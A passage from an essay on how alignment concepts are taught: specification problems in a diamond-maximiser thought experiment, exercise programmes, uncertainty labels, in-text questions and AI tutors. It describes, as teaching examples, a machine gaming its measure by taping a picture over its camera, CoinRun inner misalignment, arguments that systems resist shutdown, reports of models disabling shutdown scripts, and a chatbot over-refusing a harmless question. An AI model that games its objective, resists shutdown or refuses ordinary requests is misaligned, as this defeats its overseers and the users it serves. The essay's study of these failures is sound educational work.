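Σ P(*w* | *p*) × D(*w*),

where the sum runs over possible futures *w*, P(*w* | *p*) is the probability of a future if the machine follows the plan, and D(*w*) is the amount of diamond in it. An unlimited computer can search all the plans. The answer seems finished, but it doesn't say how the program works out D.

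Suppose D is the number of diamonds that image-recognition software counts in the machine's camera view. One plan is to make 1,000 diamonds and lay them in front of the camera. Another is to print a picture of a million diamonds and tape it over the lens. The machine chooses the picture because it gives a D of 1,000,000, while the real diamonds give 1,000.

The applicant might then define diamond by its structure, as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The pseudocode now counts the atoms in *w* that fit this definition, which requires *w* to contain a list of atoms. But the machine built its picture of the world from sensor data, and nobody told it to use atoms. It may make its predictions with quantum fields, or with a theory that no physicist has thought of. The program would then find no atoms to count and give every plan a score of zero, so the machine would have no reason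 to make diamonds.

A third attempt could let the machine learn what diamond is from 10,000 stones that a laboratory has tested. Two rules fit every result: "the stone is diamond" and "the laboratory reports that the stone is diamond". This is the same ambiguity as in CoinRun, and the rules can give different answers once the machine can bribe the technicians. Adding cases in which investigators caught a bribed technician would rule out the second rule, but not "the laboratory reports diamond and nobody ever finds out otherwise".

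People can read "count the diamond" without noticing a gap because they know how to recognise a diamond, or at least whom to ask. Writing pseudocode doesn't guarantee that they will notice, since an applicant could write *is_diamond(x)* and treat it as a finished instruction. Hebbar therefore had a good reason to tell applicants to suppose that they had run their scheme and it had failed, and to explain how it failed.

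The problem may still have a solution. Modern networks recognise many things that nobody can define in code, and an applicant could propose training one to care about diamonds. Hebbar later added instructions requiring applicants who used deep learning to specify the training details and explain why they expected the system to generalise as they claimed. Such a proposal then depends on an argument about what a trained network will pursue in new situations, which is the question behind inner misalignment.

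The problems also served as the application to work with Hebbar and Soares at MATS. People who could already think this way would have done best, so good answers can't show that the problems taught anyone anything. An applicant also can't learn from a rejection which step of their scheme failed.

### Proofs, programs and discussion

Mathematical exercises give much clearer feedback. In 2018 Scott Garrabrant published *Fixed Point Exercises*, the start of *Fixed Points*, a sequence with about 30 exercises for people who want to work on agent foundations. This mathematical branch of alignment research studies what it means to be a rational agent. A fixed point is a point that a function maps to itself.

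The first problem in Garrabrant and Eisenstat's *Topological Fixed Point Exercises* describes a row of points joined by edges. Each point is blue or green, the leftmost is blue and the rightmost is green, and the reader must show that an odd number of edges join points of different colours. From left to right, the colour changes only at those edges. An even number of changes would end on blue, so the number must be odd. Readers can check a proof like this line by line. They can also post it behind a spoiler tag, where others may find a mistake they missed. Garrabrant also invited people to point out errors in the questions.

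Garrabrant says these 30 exercises aren't directly connected to AI safety, though he thinks they prepare people to think about agent foundations. If skills transfer mainly to closely related material, a person could solve all of them and be no better at judging whether an AI system would resist being shut down.

ARENA teaches mostly through programming in pairs, which also exposes many mistakes quickly because a faulty program often crashes or produces plainly wrong numbers. In the round that ended in June 2026, participants' average confidence that they could build a DQN agent, which learns to estimate the future reward of each action, rose from 3.3 to 7.9 out of 10. Their average rating for reinforcement learning as a whole rose only from 3.0 to 6.0. These are self-ratings, but the gap may mean that participants were distinguishing between a program they had built and a field they had just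 entered, which people with an illusion of understanding fail to do.

The feedback was weaker where the work required more judgment. In the week on evaluating language models, participants often felt that the exercises gave less immediate feedback on whether they were on track. Some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, which they couldn't learn just by getting the code to run.

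Coding exercises may train engineering more than judgment about arguments. A participant could implement a training method perfectly and still believe that a theorem shows the resulting system will seek power. Programming probably does help people understand how training works. Someone who has written the line of code that uses the reward to adjust the policy is less likely to think that the policy consults the reward as it acts.

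BlueDot Impact's exercises rely on other people to find mistakes. Its *Template Session Plan* (2024), a facilitator guide that BlueDot has since replaced, has participants teach each other cases of misalignment in pairs, without looking at their notes. Each learner must be able to explain from memory what the system was supposed to do, what it did, and which type of misalignment this was and why. Some learners then explain their case to the whole group, and the person who taught them says whether the account is accurate. The exercise combines retrieval with explanation, and it is hard to complete just by agreeing with the teacher. But the teacher can check the account only against their own understanding, so an error can pass from teacher to learner unnoticed.

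In the next session, participants choose a failure of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgments of its answers. They guess the cause and decide whether the misalignment is outer, inner or neither. In one case, a chatbot refused to answer "where can I get coke" because it confused cola with cocaine. If people had rewarded refusals like this one during training, the feedback was at fault and the misalignment was outer. If they had rewarded only refusals to help with buying drugs, the chatbot had generalised badly from good feedback, and the misalignment was inner on a generalisation-based definition. Participants can't tell which happened from the refusal alone, so the best answer says what else they would need to find out. Later in the session, they try to produce one of the failures in a real chatbot and can see for themselves whether they have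 succeeded.

Another activity in the same plan is less helpful. Participants vote on statements such as "AIs will compete with humans for resources", and the plan encourages them to go with their gut response. They then discuss which beliefs led them to vote differently. This is a sensible way to start a conversation, but participants don't have to say whether each statement is based on a theorem, an experiment or an informal argument.

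BlueDot Impact still includes written work in its current courses. It asks participants in *Technical AI Safety* to spend two to three hours reading and writing before each two-hour discussion with about eight peers. *AGI Strategy* has parts called "Examining the objections" and "Your assessment of the situation", and *Frontier AI Governance* has one called "Argue it out (with yourself)". If these parts match their titles, they give more practice at weighing arguments than ARENA's programming does. They are harder to mark, though, because a thoughtful assessment can be wrong without a visible failure like a program crash.

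### Who finishes, and what they learn

Of the 27 people who started ARENA's summer round, 26 finished, but this is a poor guide to what newcomers would do. ARENA chose them from 571 applicants using a coding test and interviews, and they studied in person for up to five weeks with teaching assistants nearby. Even with this support, some reported getting only about halfway through the interpretability material, and one doubted that they would have learned even 10% of the curriculum alone. A person who has just watched a film at home has none of this support. There seem to be no published figures on how many people have worked through Ngo's, Hebbar's or Garrabrant's problems.

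Course organisers could respond by assigning less work. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group at MIT, assigns none outside its weekly meetings. That probably keeps more people coming, but it leaves all the practice to discussion, where a quiet member can avoid it. A two-minute question, like the one about the vacuum cleaner, would suit more people than an open research problem.

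Learners may also pick up the views of whoever wrote the exercises. A person who works through ten problems of the form "explain why this proposal fails" practises finding faults but not merits, and may come to feel they have discovered for themselves that nothing works. Applicants who want a place with a particular mentor also have a reason to write what they think the mentor believes. Hebbar limited this risk by asking for loopholes in the arguments for disaster, and Ngo by asking what it might look like for a popular hypothesis about neural networks to be false. Both also left room for disagreement. Ngo, for example, told readers to keep asking whether each exercise was useful.

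Practice can make people more overconfident. Suppose a newcomer expects to classify 55% of new cases correctly and gets 40%. They then get nine out of ten exercises modelled on CoinRun right, so they expect 90% on the next set of new cases, but get 50%. Their accuracy has risen by 10 points, but the gap between their expected and actual scores has grown from 15 points to 40. Every exercise stated the reward and had one clear answer, so their success was a poor guide to cases that don't state the reward.

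ARENA has looked for a related kind of overconfidence by asking participants at the end of the programme how accurately they had rated their skills at the start. In the round that ended in February 2026, roughly equal numbers thought they had overestimated themselves, underestimated themselves or been about right. In the summer round, most thought they had been about right, and only two thought they had overestimated themselves. People who finish a course overconfident would also misjudge their earlier ratings, so the question can't detect overconfidence that the exercises produced.

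Exercise writers can guard against it by varying the cases and leaving the training objective out of some of them. The pull-request quiz is a good model because readers can check their two answers against each other. Learners could also write down how confident they are before they see any solution. Someone who wrote "90%" beside every answer and got half of them wrong would then have a record of their overconfidence, provided the cases differed enough from the ones they had practised on. Someone still has to read open-ended answers and find the step that fails, which is slow work for a facilitator with a group of eight. An AI tutor could share this work only if its judgments were reliable.

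## What writers and course designers can change in the explainer

Most people who watch a film about AI risk will never do any exercises on it, so anything meant to correct their confidence has to be in the film itself. The same applies to articles, course readings and chatbot answers. A writer can add a warning, label how well supported each claim is, ask questions along the way, or show where a concept stops applying. Some writers might also be tempted to make the prose harder, on the theory that easy prose misleads people.

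### Warnings

Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues have tested four kinds of warning on non-experts who read easy or difficult texts, mostly about health. In one experiment, Scharrer, Stadtler and Bromme (2014, *You'd Better Ask an Expert*) told some undergraduates that the state of knowledge on a topic was complex, told others that it was uncomplex, and told the rest nothing about it. Easy texts made the students more willing to rely on their own decision about a claim, but this increase was smaller when they considered the topic complex. A note about complexity therefore has to convince readers that the topic is complex.

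In *Judging scientific information*, Scharrer, Stadtler and Bromme (2019) attributed health texts to more and less credible authors in two experiments, with 48 and 53 undergraduates. The students agreed less strongly and less confidently with the less credible authors. They still agreed more with easy texts than with difficult ones, even in the second experiment, where the researchers made the contrast between the sources stronger.

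*Watch Out* (Scharrer, Paper and Stadtler, 2022) tested a notice, like those on social networks, that independent fact-checkers disputed the information. The 41 participants, who had no medical training, became more sceptical of the invented health claims, but easy texts kept their advantage. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest reduction in that advantage.

Accounts of the fourth warning, that a claim is controversial, don't quite agree. Salzmann and colleagues report that it reduced the effect of easy text on readers' agreement and trust in their own decision, but not on credibility or the wish to consult an expert. According to a bibliography's summary, *Easy to Understand but Difficult to Decide* (Bromme, Britt and colleagues, 2013) found that controversy made no difference to how much easy text increased readers' self-reliance. The two accounts are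 consistent if "self-reliance" means not wanting to consult an expert, but the summary doesn't define the term.

| Warning | What changed | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| The topic is complex | Easy text raised reliance on one's own decision by less | Some of the easiness effect remained |
| The claim is controversial | Easy text had less effect on agreement and trust in one's own decision | Its effect on credibility and the wish to consult an expert |
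| The source is weak | Agreement and confidence fell | The advantage of easy text |
| Fact-checkers dispute it | Agreement and credibility fell, and the wish to consult an expert rose | The advantage of easy text |

The last two warnings may be more useful to a writer than they seem. Suppose readers rate their agreement at 5 out of 7 after an easy text and 4 after a difficult one, and a warning lowers both ratings by a point. The one-point gap remains, so the warning hasn't reduced the easiness effect. But a writer of explainers is only concerned with the easy text, and its readers now rate their agreement at 4, the same as readers of the difficult text who saw no warning.

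Whether that is an improvement depends on the claim. A general warning at the top of an alignment explainer could lower belief in the CoinRun experiment, which anyone can repeat, as much as belief in a forecast about superintelligence. Readers would then be more cautious but no better at distinguishing the two kinds of claim. These experiments show changes in trust and agreement, but none asked people to explain anything, so they don't show whether anyone judged their own understanding more accurately. Salzmann and colleagues' debiasing video, a longer and more general warning, changed none of the ratings in their study.

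People respond to labels on particular claims. *Online misinformation warning labels work despite distrust of fact-checkers* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) reports 21 experiments in which labels reduced belief in posts marked as false, even among participants who strongly distrusted fact-checkers. Few claims in alignment explainers are simply false, though, so a reader mostly needs to know whether a claim rests on a definition, a proof, an experiment or an argument.

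### Labels for how well supported a claim is

The nearest research comes from medicine, where systematic reviewers already grade the quality of evidence. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) showed American adults an infographic about eye protection and COVID-19. In their second experiment, with 1,191 people, the infographic labelled the quality of the evidence as high, labelled it as low, or didn't mention it. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.68 with the "high" label, 4.07 with the "low" label and 4.48 with no label.

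People noticed the label and used it, although the gap in trust between "low" and no label was only about a quarter of a standard deviation. People who saw no label trusted the information almost as much as those who saw "high", and the difference was not significant. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people may assume evidence is good unless told otherwise, or may start from a neutral view and react more strongly to bad news. In either case, readers trust a weak claim more when the writer leaves out its status than when the writer labels it honestly.

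Subtler signals of uncertainty have much less effect. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020) gave members of the German public a summary of research on Oroxil, an invented drug for tinnitus. Some read that studies *show* it *can* reduce tinnitus, and others that studies *indicate* it *may*. The groups did not differ significantly in how effective they thought the drug was. If the same holds for alignment explainers, the editor who changed "alleged" to "hypothesised" in the EA Forum's entry on instrumental convergence probably changed few readers' beliefs.

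Büchter and colleagues also listed specific reasons for doubt. When the summary mentioned that the studies were small and that the company had not published all of them, 56% of readers thought the drug, Oroxil, might possibly help and 29% thought it was unclear. When the summary also mentioned that all the participants had been exposed to loud noise at work, the figures were 47% and 37%. Büchter and colleagues conclude that even a large amount of uncertainty had little impact. That describes the change fairly, but about 85% of each group chose one of these two cautious answers, so most of these readers were not overconfident about Oroxil to begin with.

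A label also fails if readers don't know what it means. In *Caution, Preprint!*, Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle (2022) described five psychological findings to 204 people in Germany, either as peer-reviewed articles or as preprints, which are papers that researchers release before other scientists have checked them. People rated the articles' credibility at 4.24 on average and the preprints' at 4.09, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A larger American study gave the same result. When the researchers explained peer review and said that preprints had not been through it, people found the preprints less credible. A shorter explanation also reduced the preprints' credibility.

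Another study had less success with short explanations. In *Public understanding of preprints*, Fleerackers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2024) asked people what "preprint" meant after they had read a news story about one. Only 28% of students and 10% of the general public gave an answer that matched any part of the scholarly definition. One person answered, "Easier for the reader to understand." Some of the stories included a definition, which helped the students but not the general public. The two studies measured different things, since a reader might trust a finding less after an explanation and still be unable to define the term ten minutes later. But a YouTube film's audience is closer to the general public than to the students in a university research pool.

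For an alignment explainer, this evidence favours a label that is explicit, attached to one claim and written in ordinary words. Here is a short passage on instrumental convergence without one:

> An AI system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not work towards the goal afterwards. Advanced systems will therefore tend to resist being shut down.

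And here is the same passage with a label:

> An AI system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not work towards the goal afterwards. Advanced systems will therefore tend to resist being shut down. **How well supported is this?** It is an argument, and specialists disagree about the second sentence. Mathematicians have proved something similar for ideal agents with randomly chosen goals, but developers don't choose goals at random. Some models have disabled shutdown scripts in tests, for reasons that are still unclear.

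Besides lowering trust, the label separates what would be useful to a system from what the system will do, a distinction readers of Bostrom and Russell can easily miss, and it keeps readers from taking the theorem as proof of the whole passage. A one-word tag such as "speculative" would do neither and might lead readers to dismiss a serious argument.

It also more than doubles the length of the passage, so a writer could not do this for every sentence. But if only a few claims are labelled, readers may take the others as established. To avoid this, a writer could label the three or four claims on which the conclusion depends and tell readers at the start that the rest is background. Nobody has tested a label like this on alignment readers. The sorting task described earlier would show whether it works.

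### Questions inside the text

A question in the explainer makes readers produce an answer themselves instead of giving them someone else's judgment, as a label does. Unlike a separate exercise set, it also reaches people who had not planned to practise.

In *Interpolated Memory Tests Reduce Mind Wandering and Improve Learning of Online Lectures* (2013), Szpunar, Khan and Schacter split a recorded statistics lecture into segments and gave some students a short test after each one. These students reported less mind-wandering, took more notes and did better on the final segment than students who restudied the material or did unrelated work. In a 2014 follow-up on overconfidence, short tests between segments also made students' predictions of their scores more accurate. This is unusually direct support for such tests because the researchers measured both confidence and performance.

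Some evidence also supports asking readers for a prediction before showing them the answer. In *Classroom Demonstrations* (2004), Crouch, Fagen and colleagues compared several ways of showing physics demonstrations to Harvard students. Students who only watched a demonstration were hardly better at explaining the result later than students who had never seen it. Those who first wrote down what they expected did somewhat better. Kim, Reinecke and Hullman (2017) found a similar effect with interactive graphics in *Explaining the Gap*. People who predicted the data by drawing a line on an empty chart before the real data appeared remembered the data better afterwards.

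Film-makers could easily use CoinRun to have viewers predict a result before seeing it. After showing the agent collect the coin at the end of several levels, the narrator could move the coin, pause the film and ask where the agent will go. Most viewers will probably say "to the coin", and when the agent runs past it, they will have a wrong prediction to explain. If the narrator shows the result first, the same viewers may feel that it was obvious.

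Cruz and Lombrozo found that people who tried to come up with their own explanations gave less inflated ratings to poor explanations containing jargon. After introducing "mesa-optimiser", a writer could ask readers to explain what happened to the vacuum cleaner without using the word.

These questions drive away some of the audience. A student in an experiment has to answer, but a viewer at home can skip the pause or close the tab, and those most likely to do so may be the ones who know least. A writer who adds a question should therefore check how many people continue past it and how well they do. The question should also require more than repeating the definition the reader has just seen.

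### Contrast cases

Explainers usually teach inner misalignment with one or two good examples, which show that the term applies but not which features make it apply. Someone who has seen only CoinRun could decide that the term means "an AI that does badly in a new place", "an AI that ignores its reward" or "an AI that fails at a video game", since all three fit the example.

In 1970 the computer scientist Patrick Winston used what he called near misses to solve this problem for a machine. His program learned what an arch is from descriptions of toy blocks. From an example of two uprights with a block across the top, it could not determine which details were essential. Winston then gave it an example of the same blocks with the uprights touching, labeled as *not* an arch. Only the gap between the uprights had changed, so the program could infer that an arch needs one.

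The same method works on paper for inner misalignment. In each case below, the designers want the agent to fetch the coin, the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, and the agent finishes a new level without fetching it.

| Reward in training | What the agent does in the new level | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| For touching the coin | Dodges every obstacle and runs past the coin to the end | Inner misalignment |
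| For reaching the right-hand end | Dodges every obstacle and runs past the coin to the end | Outer misalignment |
| For touching the coin | Turns back towards the coin and falls into the lava | Neither; it lacked the skill |

The second row differs from the first only in the reward, and the third differs from the first only in the behaviour. Together they rule out all three mistaken ideas, because every agent does badly in a new level of a video game and two of them leave the coin that would have earned their training reward. A text that teaches the 2019 definition would also need a case of an agent that runs right by reflex, without searching for a route. For instrumental convergence, a useful near miss is a system whose developers rewarded it directly for staying on. It would also resist shutdown, but as a goal in itself rather than a means to another goal.

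Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn's review of experiments, *Learning Through Case Comparisons* (2013), found that people who compared cases learned more, by about half a standard deviation on average, than people who studied cases one at a time or in other ways. They also did better when they got the general principle after the comparison, which suggests putting the table before the definition. But in many of the experiments people looked for what the cases had in common, whereas with a near miss they have to find a difference. The argument for near misses therefore rests more on the logic of Winston's program than on this review.

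The table always states the reward, so it could make readers overconfident, just as easy exercises can. Writers could add a fourth row that leaves the reward blank and gives "can't tell" as the verdict.

### AI tutors

Unlike a printed table, an AI tutor can ask questions and respond to the reader's answers. It can also just give the answer, and which it does seems to matter a great deal.

The clearest trial is in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues. Nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised mathematics with their usual notes and textbooks, an ordinary GPT-4 chat interface, or a version designed to give hints instead of answers. They all then took an exam without AI.

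| Practised with | Score during practice, against notes alone | Exam score without AI, against notes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gives hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Students who used the ordinary chat learned less but did not think they had. The hint-giving tutor prevented this damage to learning, but students who used it wrongly thought they had done better on the exam than the others. Both groups had taken their success during practice as a sign of their own ability, which is close to what Aslanov and Felmer's small chatbot experiment suggested.

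The trial does not isolate the effect of withholding answers. The hint-giving version also contained the teachers' solutions and notes on common mistakes, while the ordinary chat often got the problems wrong, so some of the ordinary chat's users may have done badly on the exam because they had copied errors. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so repeating the trial today would better test whether getting the answer too easily causes the harm.

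An AI tutor can also improve learning. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues report a trial with 194 Harvard physics students. Each student studied one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in a class built around group work. The tutor took them through problems a step at a time, using solutions the instructors had written. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. But they were tested straight after the lessons, so the trial doesn't show whether the gains lasted. It also doesn't show which part of the tutor's design helped, because it compared the tutor with a class rather than with a chatbot that gives answers.

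Physics and mathematics have settled answers that instructors can load into tutoring software. Tutoring software for alignment would need a settled answer for each case, even when the right response is to ask what the training objective was. A site such as AISafety.info could start with something smaller. When a visitor asks what inner misalignment is, the chatbot could answer, describe an unfamiliar case, and ask whether it counts as inner misalignment before giving its own judgment.

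### The cost of making things harder

Several of these changes slow readers down, but that is not their purpose. In *Research Debt* (2017), an essay in the online machine-learning journal Distill, Chris Olah and Shan Carter compared reaching the front of a research field to climbing a mountain, and argued that much of the climb is unnecessary. Researchers leave behind poor explanations, half-digested ideas, and bad notation, and everyone who comes later has to work around them. Because people are used to this, they treat the struggle as a rite of passage.

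Olah and Carter's main argument is that a writer explains an idea once, but every reader has to understand it separately. If 10,000 people each lose six minutes to a confusing paragraph, they lose 1,000 hours in total, and a writer who spent a week rewriting it would have saved most of that time. Some readers would also have given up, and in alignment these might include officials who needed to know the argument or people who would have made good researchers. Experiments on science communication broadly support clear writing too. *How to Communicate Science* (2024), a systematic review of 171 publications, recommends avoiding jargon and structuring texts carefully.

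By the same calculation, a prediction question that takes six minutes uses 1,000 hours of readers' time, so it has to help them enough to justify that. Evidence on recorded lectures suggests that a good question can. Deliberately difficult text also takes readers longer, but the evidence suggests that it usually doesn't help them enough to justify the extra time.

Diemand-Yauman, Oppenheimer and Vaughan started much of the research on hard-to-read text with *Fortune Favors the Bold (and the Italicized)* (2011). They found that people remembered more from material in a hard-to-read font, both in a laboratory and in high-school classes. The idea was that effort makes people think more carefully. Later studies mostly failed to find the benefit. Xie, Zhou and Liu combined the results in *Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes in a Text-Based Educational Context* (2018) and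 found that hard-to-read text improved neither recall nor transfer. It took longer to read and lowered people's estimates of how much they had learned.

Making a page harder to read can reduce readers' overconfidence without improving their understanding. Suppose readers of a clear page expect to get 70% on a test and score 50%, while readers of the same page in pale italics expect 60% and also score 50%. The second group is overconfident by 10 points instead of 20, but they know no more than the first group and took longer to read the page. Readers who had understood the page would also lose confidence, without good reason.

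Leaving gaps in the explanation has worked better than ugly type, though not for beginners. In *Are Good Texts Always Better?* (1996), McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues gave students more and less coherent versions of a biology text. Students who already knew something about the subject did better on inference questions after reading the less coherent version, probably because they filled in the gaps themselves. Students who knew little, like most readers of an alignment explainer, did better with the more coherent version.

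Difficulty seems to help newcomers when it comes from the ideas rather than the presentation. In *Saying the Wrong Thing* (2008), Derek Muller and his colleagues compared physics videos for first-year students. Some videos gave only a clear, correct explanation, while others also raised common misconceptions and explained why they were wrong. Students reported more mental effort with the second kind and learned more from them. An alignment film could do the same with the belief that a system trained on the right reward must have the right goal. Someone could defend that belief on screen before the film shows an agent running past the coin it was rewarded for reaching.
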